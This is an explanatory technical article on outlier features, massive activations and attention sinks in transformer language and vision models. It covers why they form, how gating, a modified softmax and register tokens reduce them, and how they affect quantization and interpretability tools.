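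In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. The two measures peaked at about the same time in training. When the researchers reduced each layer's contribution to the stream but kept normalization, tokens became less alike and outliers shrank. The equation doesn't prove that similarity causes outliers, since the correlation term could absorb all of the increase. But it shows how something could make tokens share a large component while the optimizer determines whether that component is concentrated in one coordinate.

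### Does "emergent with scale" still stand?

Outliers can appear in models far smaller than the 6.7 billion weights at which they were claimed to emerge. Caples and Neuhaus produced them in a model with 12 million. Large models also don't have to develop extreme outliers. When He and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 7 billion weights, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with standard normalization but stayed below 10 without it. The two versions predicted equally well, though the researchers only had the resources to train them on 6 billion tokens.

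Among models trained in similar ways, larger ones have still had larger outliers, shared by more of their layers, and 8-bit compression fails once the values grow too large for its rounding steps. Size therefore seems to magnify a tendency that comes from the training method. A direct test would compare a training method that limits outliers with one that doesn't, at several sizes well beyond 7 billion weights. This would be very expensive. Ahmadian and colleagues needed about 20 days on 2,048 processor cores to train just their 52-billion-weight model.

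## What do the outliers do inside the model?

Language models contain two kinds of abnormally large value that are easy to confuse. An outlier feature, the kind that interfered with 8-bit compression, is a coordinate of the residual stream that is large for many tokens. A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token's vector, and it is usually much larger. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median.

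| | Outlier feature | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | Many | A few, such as the first |
| Size | From 6 to about 95 in the models Dettmers describes | Often over 1,000 |
| Number in LLaMA2-7B | 10 coordinates | At most four values, in two coordinates |

None of those 10 coordinates has massive activations, and neither does any of the 25 outlier features in the 13-billion-weight version of the model. Earlier researchers didn't distinguish outlier features from massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues note that Timkey and van Schijndel had seen values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2, so some of the outliers in the 2021 papers were probably massive activations.

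Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, meaning that they receive much of the attention even though their content matters little. The way a head divides its attention helps explain both.

### Why a head has to attend to something

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier token, it takes the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, then divides by a constant. The softmax function, which also turns CLIP's scores into probabilities, turns these scores into attention weights. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

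A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head's output is useful only when there is an apostrophe to attend to, and every other token gets a score of −2. For simplicity, each value is a single number, 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for a sink in first position.

| Situation | Scores of the four tokens | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
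| No apostrophe, no sink | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 |
| No apostrophe, sink first | 3, −2, −2, −2 | 98%, 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% | 0.02 |
| Apostrophe last, sink first | 3, −2, −2, 7 | 1.8%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 98% | 0.98 |

Without a sink, the head adds the average of four irrelevant tokens' value vectors to the residual stream. Lowering all the scores to −100 would make no difference, because only the gaps between scores matter. A sink lets the head add almost nothing until an apostrophe appears.

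### Keeping the first four tokens

Researchers noticed this pattern years before it got its current name. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace it to papers from 2019 that called it "null attention" or, in BERT, a "no-op". It became a practical problem when engineers tried to keep chatbots running through very long conversations.

To avoid repeating work, a language model stores the key and value of every token it has processed, so its memory use grows with the text. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this works until the model discards those of the first few tokens, when its predictions collapse. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens.

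| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Something has to occupy the first positions, but it matters much less what it is. Line breaks worked almost as well as the opening words of a book, which can't matter this much to a sentence thousands of words later. In the softmax example, deleting the sink from the second row would raise the weight of each remaining token from 0.7% to 33%, and the output from 0.02 to 1. If this happens in most heads at once, later layers receive sums unlike any they received in training.

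The effect of removing the first tokens depends on the model. Without them, Falcon-7B's perplexity was 17.90 instead of 12.12, while MPT-7B's was 460 instead of 15. Keeping one initial token was enough to prevent the increase in both models, but Llama-2-7B benefited from keeping more. Its perplexity was 3,360 with none, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several sinks when their training texts have no consistent first token. When they trained a small model with the same placeholder at the start of every text, that placeholder was the only initial token they needed to keep.

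The StreamingLLM method keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. It ran stably on texts of up to four million tokens and was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the recent tokens at every step. It doesn't give the model a longer memory, though, because the model can't use the tokens it has discarded from the middle of the text.

Like the study of outliers in 8-bit compression, this research began with an anomaly. The researchers wanted to make streaming more efficient and found the sinks when they asked why the obvious method failed. They coined the term "attention sink" and proposed softmax as the explanation, but didn't show how a model makes one token attract so much attention.

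### Large values that carry no information

Sun, Chen and colleagues linked attention sinks to massive activations. These activations appear at the same coordinates regardless of the text, but the tokens where they occur vary between models.

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token, first full stop or line break |
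| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

The researchers changed these values at the layer where they first appear, then let the model continue as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
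|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four outliers disabled the smaller model, while zeroing four numbers of ordinary size did no harm. This test alone has the same weakness as the one by Dettmers and colleagues, because zero is very far from the outliers' usual values. The last row shows that the model works just as well when these values are the same for every text. The model therefore needs large values in these places, but they carry no information about the text.

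A constant that a network adds regardless of its input is called a bias, like *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*. Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed that models use massive activations to build a bias into attention, which normally has no such term. To test this, they supplied one directly by giving each head a learned key *k*′ and a learned value *v*′:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*; *k*′, *v*′) = softmax(*Q*[*K*ᵀ *k*′] / √*d*) [*V*; *v*′ᵀ]

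Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. The added pair behaves like an extra token that is always available but isn't part of the text. A small GPT-2 model trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one and had no massive activations. Adding a placeholder token at the start of the text, as Xiao and colleagues had done, didn't remove them.

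It was still unclear whether the bias has to add anything. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every later token, which might itself be useful. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) therefore fixed *v*′ at zero, so the extra pair could absorb attention but contribute nothing. They trained models with about 60 million weights and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

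| Added to attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and value | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The extra key, with its value fixed at zero, was enough to replace the first token as the sink. When the researchers fixed the value at a large constant instead, the sink moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence, at least in small models, that heads need somewhere to put attention where it adds very little to their output.

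### From a large value to a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another group, found that one or two early feedforward layers write massive activations into the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer does this. The large values stay there because each later layer only adds to the stream. Near the end of the model, another feedforward layer cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

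Units in these feedforward layers multiply two weighted sums of the input. One sum first passes through a smooth cutoff, but for the affected tokens the cutoff makes almost no difference. In the units responsible for massive activations, the two sets of weights are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square:

new value ≈ *λ*(*s* · *h*)²

The vector *h* is the normalized input, *s* is a direction of length 1, and *λ* is a fixed number. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, normalization gives *h* a length of 64. With *λ* = 1, a token whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with *s* produces (0.8 × 64)² ≈ 2,621. A token at a typical random angle has a similarity of about 1/64 and produces about 1. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same *s*, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

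*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate of this layer's input controls whether massive activations appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the paper's analysis reduces the layer's output to a quadratic form.

The first token has the right direction because a head processing it can attend only to that token, so the attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to the first token of every text. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each item of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% of them developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks can get the right direction in a similar way, because early heads processing them put most of their attention on the token itself.

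The next attention layer normalizes the vector before using it. Apart from the learned weights, this divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √4,096 = 64. Suppose a first token has massive activations of 2,600 and −1,500, and all its other coordinates are about 0.2 in size.

| Coordinate | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| First massive activation | 2,600 | 55.4 |
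| Second massive activation | −1,500 | −32.0 |
| Any other coordinate of this token | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| The same coordinate in a token without massive activations | 0.2 | 1 |

Normalization removes almost all the differences between first tokens, so the head receives nearly the same vector for every text. Training can then produce matrices that turn that vector into a suitable key and value.

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than other tokens' vectors, but its key and value are much shorter. The token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, and attention scores depend on the angle between query and key as well as their lengths. Because the token's value is short, this attention adds little to the output.

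The order in which massive activations and the sink appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in a Pythia model, and in the same layer in a Llama model.

### When one weight disables a model

Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single weight, which they called a super weight, can disable a language model with billions of weights, even though transformers tolerate pruning well. The way massive activations form may explain this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a few abnormally large weights in the matrix that carries the critical units' output to the affected coordinates, and noted that this agrees with Yu's findings. Removing such a weight could prevent the massive activation from forming, which would do the same kind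 of damage as setting the activation to zero.

A replication suggests that the effect is real but harder to find in some models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed it in two OLMo models and others that Yu's group had tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, removing the largest weights did no harm, even though Qwen's largest weight (1.20) exceeded OLMo-1B's (0.83). Size alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight. Qwen and Gemma could still have one elsewhere, or several weights could produce the effect together.

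### Four accounts of what sinks are for

The apostrophe head in the softmax example is based on a real one that Barbero and colleagues describe in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start of the text otherwise. The start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large change when its condition is met and almost none when it isn't. This supports the view that a sink lets a head do nothing, which Bondarenko's group had already proposed to explain outliers. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows that softmax transformers need sinks for one class of tasks that depend on a trigger.

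Gu and colleagues put more emphasis on softmax itself. They replaced it with a function that gives each token an attention weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, there were no massive activations, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, making the new weights sum to one brought the sinks back. These results fit the do-nothing account just as well, because a head that can give every token a weight near zero doesn't need a sink to stay inactive. The two accounts are compatible, since softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one and a sink lets the head stay inactive despite that.

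Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down by letting attention heads do nothing. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the other tokens' vectors changed much more if they had removed the start token. But in their own small models, removing a start token that had always been present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so part of the difference in Gemma may be because the model no longer works properly.

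The over-mixing account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention rises from 46% at 8 billion weights to 78% at 405 billion. However, Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold and saw a clear increase with size in only one of the five families they compared.

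The evidence on text length conflicts more directly. In Barbero's models, which had about 120 million weights, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and became more common as the texts got longer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights and found about as many sinks with a maximum of 256 tokens (42%) as with 4,096 (46%). When they computed the loss only from the 1,024th token onwards, the figure fell to 13% and perplexity didn't change. If sinks mainly protected long texts from over-mixing, they should have been at least as common in this model. Sun and Canziani's team thinks sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text when distant text is irrelevant. That still limits mixing, but it means sinks are one useful strategy for handling long contexts rather than a requirement.

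A fourth account concerns massive activations more than sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, set out to explain why the vectors in a model's middle layers seem to occupy very few directions. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The researchers proved that a single direction accounts for at least

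*M* + *αR*

of the total, *M* + *R*, where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. If the first vector has a length of 3,000 and there are 1,000 others with a length of 12.8, then *M* is 9,000,000 and *R* is about 164,000. One direction therefore accounts for at least 98% of the total, even if *α* is zero.

Researchers have suggested that models mix information in early layers, compress it in the middle ones and refine it in the last. To test whether massive activations cause the compression, they stopped the first feedforward layer of LLaMA3 8B from changing the start token's vector. The massive activation didn't form, the attention sinks disappeared, and a measure of how many directions the vectors occupy rose from 0.02 bits to between 0.4 and 0.5.

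The theorem is correct but shows less than the word "compression" suggests. In the example, the 1,000 other vectors can point in any direction, and the collection still looks compressed because one vector is so long. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that *αR* is small compared with *M* in the relevant layers, so the measure mostly detects the massive activation. To show that the model compresses information about the text, you would have to leave out the first token.

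### Can a model have one without the other?

The LLaMA3 experiment shows that a trained model's sinks can depend on its massive activations, but it can't show whether a model trained without them would form sinks another way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens.

| Training setup | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
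|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only on tokens 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalization removed most or all of the massive activations without making predictions worse, but the models still used the first token as a sink. The last row shows few sinks despite activations ten times as large as usual. Once normalization has made the rest of the vector negligible, making a massive activation larger has little effect. This also explains why a model trained without weight decay had activations above 12,000 but no more sinks than usual.

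Two other tests also show that massive activations and attention sinks can be suppressed separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes V-scale, a training change that weakens the gradients reaching the value vectors. V-scale suppressed massive activations but not sinks. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* cites a modified softmax that removed sinks but left massive activations.

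These experiments favour the view that sinks let heads do nothing, and that current transformers usually produce sinks through massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found further support when they gave each head an explicit gate that could turn it down, and most of the sinks disappeared. They conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of how transformers normalize the residual stream, and that neither is necessary for good predictions.

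*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* disagrees, and reports that its own change to the residual stream is evidence that massive activations have a function. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Massive activations have a function in LLaMA2, since setting them to zero destroys its performance, but another design can do without them.

One explanation may not cover every sink either. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks that look the same can perform different computations, with some suppressing a head's output and others sharing information between tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a second kind of sink, found in certain models, that differs from the one on the first token. Models also vary in how much they rely on sinks. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026),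 hiding the strongest sinks does little harm to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Sinks in these models can move or vanish between passes, so no single token can serve as a permanent place for unneeded attention.

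## Can models be built without outliers, and does it help interpretability?

If attention sinks form because a head cannot switch itself off, letting it do so should remove them, along with many of the large values that make compression harder. Researchers have tried several methods since 2023. Some change the softmax function, while others keep it and reduce the head's output.

### Clipping the weights or gating the output

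*Quantizable Transformers*, from Bondarenko's group at Qualcomm, argues that softmax makes outliers grow throughout training. In BERT, over 97% of the outliers fell on separators, full stops and commas, and heads that had no update to make put nearly all their attention on those tokens. Softmax can't make the attention weights on other tokens exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps pushing the attention scores before softmax further apart. Normalization shrinks large values before they reach the attention layer, so the feedforward layer before it has to produce even larger ones.

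The group's first remedy, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside it:

weight = clip((*ζ* − *γ*) · softmax(*x*) + *γ*, 0, 1)

Here *γ* is zero or slightly negative, and *ζ* is 1 or slightly more. With *γ* = −0.03 and *ζ* = 1, every weight below 2.9% becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.8%, so all the weights become zero and the head adds nothing.

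The other remedy, gated attention, multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

output = sigmoid(*G*(*x*)) · softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)*V*

*G* is a small network that computes a gate for each head and token. The group trained models with each design and then compressed their weights and activations to 8 bits. The last two columns give perplexity for BERT and OPT, and accuracy for the image model ViT.

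| Model | Attention | Largest value | Uncompressed | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million weights | Standard | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125 million | Clipped | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT, 125 million | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | Standard | 428 | 12.13 | 989.6 |
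| OPT, 1.3 billion | Gated | 67.2 | 12.21 | 29.95 |
| ViT | Standard | 359 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| ViT | Clipped | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
| ViT | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

Both designs worked on BERT and ViT, but clipping made OPT worse, and the researchers had no explanation. This may be because OPT processes text from left to right, so tokens near the start have too few others to spread their attention over. The gate worked on every model, although compression still more than doubled the perplexity of the largest one.

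### Adding one to the denominator

Evan Miller, a programmer, came across the Qualcomm paper while reading about quantization. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, rejected both of its remedies. He objected that clipped weights pass back no gradient and that gates add millions of parameters. The second objection is wrong for the group's simplest gate, which adds fewer than 10,000 weights to BERT's 109 million. Miller proposed a smaller change to softmax:

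weight*ᵢ* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (1 + Σ*ⱼ* exp(*xⱼ*))

The added 1 behaves like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value of 0. Unlike in ordinary softmax, lowering every score by the same amount moves all the weights towards zero. Miller wrote that he was 99.44% sure this would solve the outlier problem, but he had not tested it and invited readers to run the experiments.

Two years later, OpenAI used a version of the idea in gpt-oss, a pair of openly available language models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the work on attention sinks by Xiao and colleagues. Each head replaces the 1 with a term it learns in training:

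weight*ᵢ* = exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ*ⱼ* exp(*xⱼ*))

The model discards the share of attention that goes to *s* and doesn't rescale the remaining weights, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains. Setting *s* = 0 gives Miller's formula.

The apostrophe head from the previous section shows the difference. It gives ordinary tokens a score of −2 and an apostrophe a score of 7. Suppose the text has four tokens, all with a value of 1, and no sink token.

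| Denominator | Output without an apostrophe | Output with an apostrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With 1 added | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| With a learned *s* of 3 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

With *s* = 3, the head outputs almost nothing until an apostrophe appears, just as it did with a sink token that scored 3. With Miller's version, the head would have to learn lower scores for ordinary tokens to get the same result.

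The model card doesn't report how the learned term affects sinks or outliers, and researchers disagree. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that gpt-oss had no sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but still had outlier features. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did find sinks on the first token in the smaller gpt-oss model, especially in its middle layers. They suspect that the model still needs massive activations because the learned term has no value vector and so can't add anything to the output.

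The two groups may simply have plotted the data differently. In every other layer of gpt-oss, attention is restricted to a window of 128 tokens, so most tokens in a long text can't attend to the first one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would dilute sinks that exist only in the layers without this window.

### A gate in a larger model

The most thorough test of gating comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants, mostly in models with 15 billion weights. Their best design multiplies the head's output *Y* by a gate computed from the current token's normalized vector *X*:

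*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ sigmoid(*XW*)

*W* is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means that each coordinate of the output has its own gate. The table shows models trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the largest activation is averaged over layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One for each output coordinate | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
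| One for each head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the value vectors instead | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Can't go below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Adding one gate per head (1.6 million weights) lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million weights to the ungated model lowered it only to 5.964. The better predictions therefore don't come just from having more weights. The gate in the last row left sinks and outliers almost unchanged but still produced nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, so removing sinks isn't the whole explanation either. The researchers attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets each head compute more complicated functions.

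Gating also helped when the team extended a model's context to 128,000 tokens after training. On a long-context test at that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were nearly equal (79.77 gated, 79.50 ungated), so attention sinks apparently do little harm at lengths the model trained on.

In the 7-billion-weight models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, one gate per head cut the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. A fixed gate, which ignores the input, left 41.3% of heads with a sink. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three cases, so the improvement in prediction that the Qwen team reported may depend on the model or its training. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate also cut the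 largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2.

Some released models now use these designs. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention layers, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it had weaker sinks than the other models they examined and no prominent massive activations (the largest value was only 38.5). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses a learned term in the denominator, as gpt-oss does. It is unclear how many models released in 2026 have such a design, because developers of closed models rarely publish this kind of detail.

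### Spare tokens for images

Vision researchers found a similar problem without trying to compress anything. The LOST method uses an image model's internal state to find objects in pictures without labelled examples. It worked well with Meta's DINO model but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 was better at most other tasks. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*.

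Like some CLIP models, DINOv2 is a transformer that processes a picture in patches. At the output, most patch vectors were shorter than 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers also appeared as bright spots in the attention maps, usually in patches of plain background that looked much like their neighbors. In the largest version of DINOv2, the outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. The three smallest versions had no outliers.

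Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what these vectors contained. One probe predicted a patch's position from its vector. Others classified the whole picture from one randomly chosen patch's vector or from the class token, which normally summarizes the picture.

| Vector given to the probe | Patch position | ImageNet classes | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 65.8% | 17.1% |
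| Outlier patch | 22.8% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| Class token | Not tested | 86.0% | 87.3% |

The type of aircraft in a picture was therefore easy to predict from a patch of empty sky, though the patch's own location was hard to predict. The researchers concluded that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image. In language models, by contrast, the massive activations themselves carry no information about the text. The vision outliers may still be related to inactive heads, since the Qualcomm group had noticed that heads in ViT put most of their attention on outlier patches in the background, and that these patches had small value vectors.

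To give models storage, Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens with learned starting vectors, which they called registers and discarded at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts in DINOv2, but they settled on four. Adding registers raised LOST's score on one collection of photographs from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (84.3% to 84.8%).

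Registers also removed the outliers in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but LOST's object discovery score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Clean attention maps therefore don't guarantee better object discovery.

Registers require training a new model, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to get their effect in a model that is already trained. The researchers found the units that create the long vectors and edited their activations as the model ran, which stops the outliers from forming.

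Whether every image model needs registers depends partly on how you define an outlier. Darcet and colleagues chose a vector length of 150 by hand as the cutoff for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but it labels vectors as outliers even in models whose longest vectors are not unusual.

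### The case for keeping outliers

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that outliers are useful because they let a model shrink the other values in a vector. As with massive activations, this happens during normalization, which leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The learned normalization weights can then remove the large value, which is no longer needed. In one of the team's models, most of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004.

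This resembles Dettmers's idea that outliers help a transformer remove features, though here the features are removed during normalization. According to Qiu, Huang and colleagues, researchers studying the image generator StyleGAN saw outliers rescale signals through normalization in 2020, so the effect also occurs outside language models.

To test whether models need the outliers, the team limited how large activations could get while training models with 2 billion weights. Training broke down with a limit of 100 or less, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. But when the attention layers had gates, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the dependence on outliers therefore seems to come from attention, where gates can replace them.

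The Qwen team also replaced normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately, so that one coordinate can't shrink the others. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose by 0.259. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the same kind of replacement and saw no loss of quality. Learning rates may explain some of the disagreement. The Qwen team's standard model trained at a rate of 0.0043, while the version without normalization was stable only at 0.0005, so the two models differed in learning rate as well as normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model, so outliers may matter most at high learning rates.

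*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* offers another argument for keeping outliers. It tested whether massive activations would disappear if the residual stream had less to do, by giving models with 160 and 290 million weights a separate, protected channel for their answer. The massive activations reappeared in the new channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made them larger. This shows that training readily produces massive activations, but not that a model needs them, since gates remove most of them.

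Qiu, Huang and colleagues recommend replacing outliers with something that serves the same function. They tested two candidates in models with 24 billion weights that already had gated attention. One multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalization, so the large values appear only inside that step. The other adds a gate after normalization. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks, before and after compressing both weights and activations to 4 bits.

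| Addition | 16 bits | 4 bits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.71 | 50.89 | 1.82 |
| Learned scaling before normalization | 52.99 | 49.84 | 3.15 |
| Gate after normalization | 54.79 | 53.43 | 1.36 |

Learned scaling halved the largest activation in the residual stream, from 1,960 to 988, but compression did more damage because the large values remained inside the normalization step. The gate gave the best scores both before and after compression, though it reduced the loss from compression by less than half a point. There is therefore little reason to keep outliers in a new model if gates are available, but removing outliers outright from a finished model without gates does serious harm.

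### What outliers do to researchers' tools

The trouble with LOST is the best-documented case of outliers spoiling an interpretability tool. Attention maps of language models can mislead in a similar way. In the ungated 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received almost half of all attention, but this did not reflect the token's importance.

Outliers also distort measures of similarity, as Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021. Massive activations can also make the vectors themselves more alike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of different tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The vectors varied before the feedforward layer that creates the large values, but afterwards their cosine similarities approached 1. The next attention layer receives almost the same vector for each of these tokens, so the high similarity isn't just a flaw in the measure.

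Sparse autoencoders are vulnerable to outliers because their loss squares the error in rebuilding each vector. Suppose the first token's vector has a length of 3,000 and an ordinary one has a length of 12.8. A 1% error on the first token adds 30² = 900 to the loss, while failing to rebuild an ordinary token at all adds only 12.8² ≈ 164. Much of the training would therefore go toward rebuilding a vector that is nearly the same for every text.

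For this reason, researchers often leave out the first token when they train sparse autoencoders. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, this misses the massive activations on the first full stop or line break. Excluding any token whose vector is far longer than usual would be more reliable. With a gated model, the exclusion might not be necessary.

### Did compression redirect interpretability?

Researchers moved from studying single units to studying directions and learned features because most units responded to several unrelated things. The dates don't support the idea that a failed attempt to compress language models caused this change, since researchers had found outlier coordinates in BERT before *LLM.int8()* made them famous.

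Compression made outliers a more prominent subject. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied them at Anthropic in 2023. The outliers contradicted a simplification in Elhage's 2021 framework, which treated all coordinates of the residual stream alike, so the work made a narrow correction to interpretability theory.

Other researchers have since tried to explain the mechanisms behind outliers and sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer and reports that they make the vectors in later layers less diverse. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to a constant that each head adds to its queries. Setting that constant to zero nearly eliminated the sink. Llama models have sinks but compute their queries without such a constant, so this explanation can't apply to every model.

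Interpretability's influence on model design is easier to document than the reverse. The Qualcomm group inspected attention maps to find out why compression failed, which is effectively interpretability work, and its explanation led it to propose a gate. Miller read the paper and proposed his softmax, which OpenAI cites for gpt-oss. The Qwen team calls the Qualcomm paper the work closest to its own study of gates. By contrast, SmoothQuant, 8-bit number formats and the gate after normalization have remained engineering tools that make models cheaper to run or more accurate.

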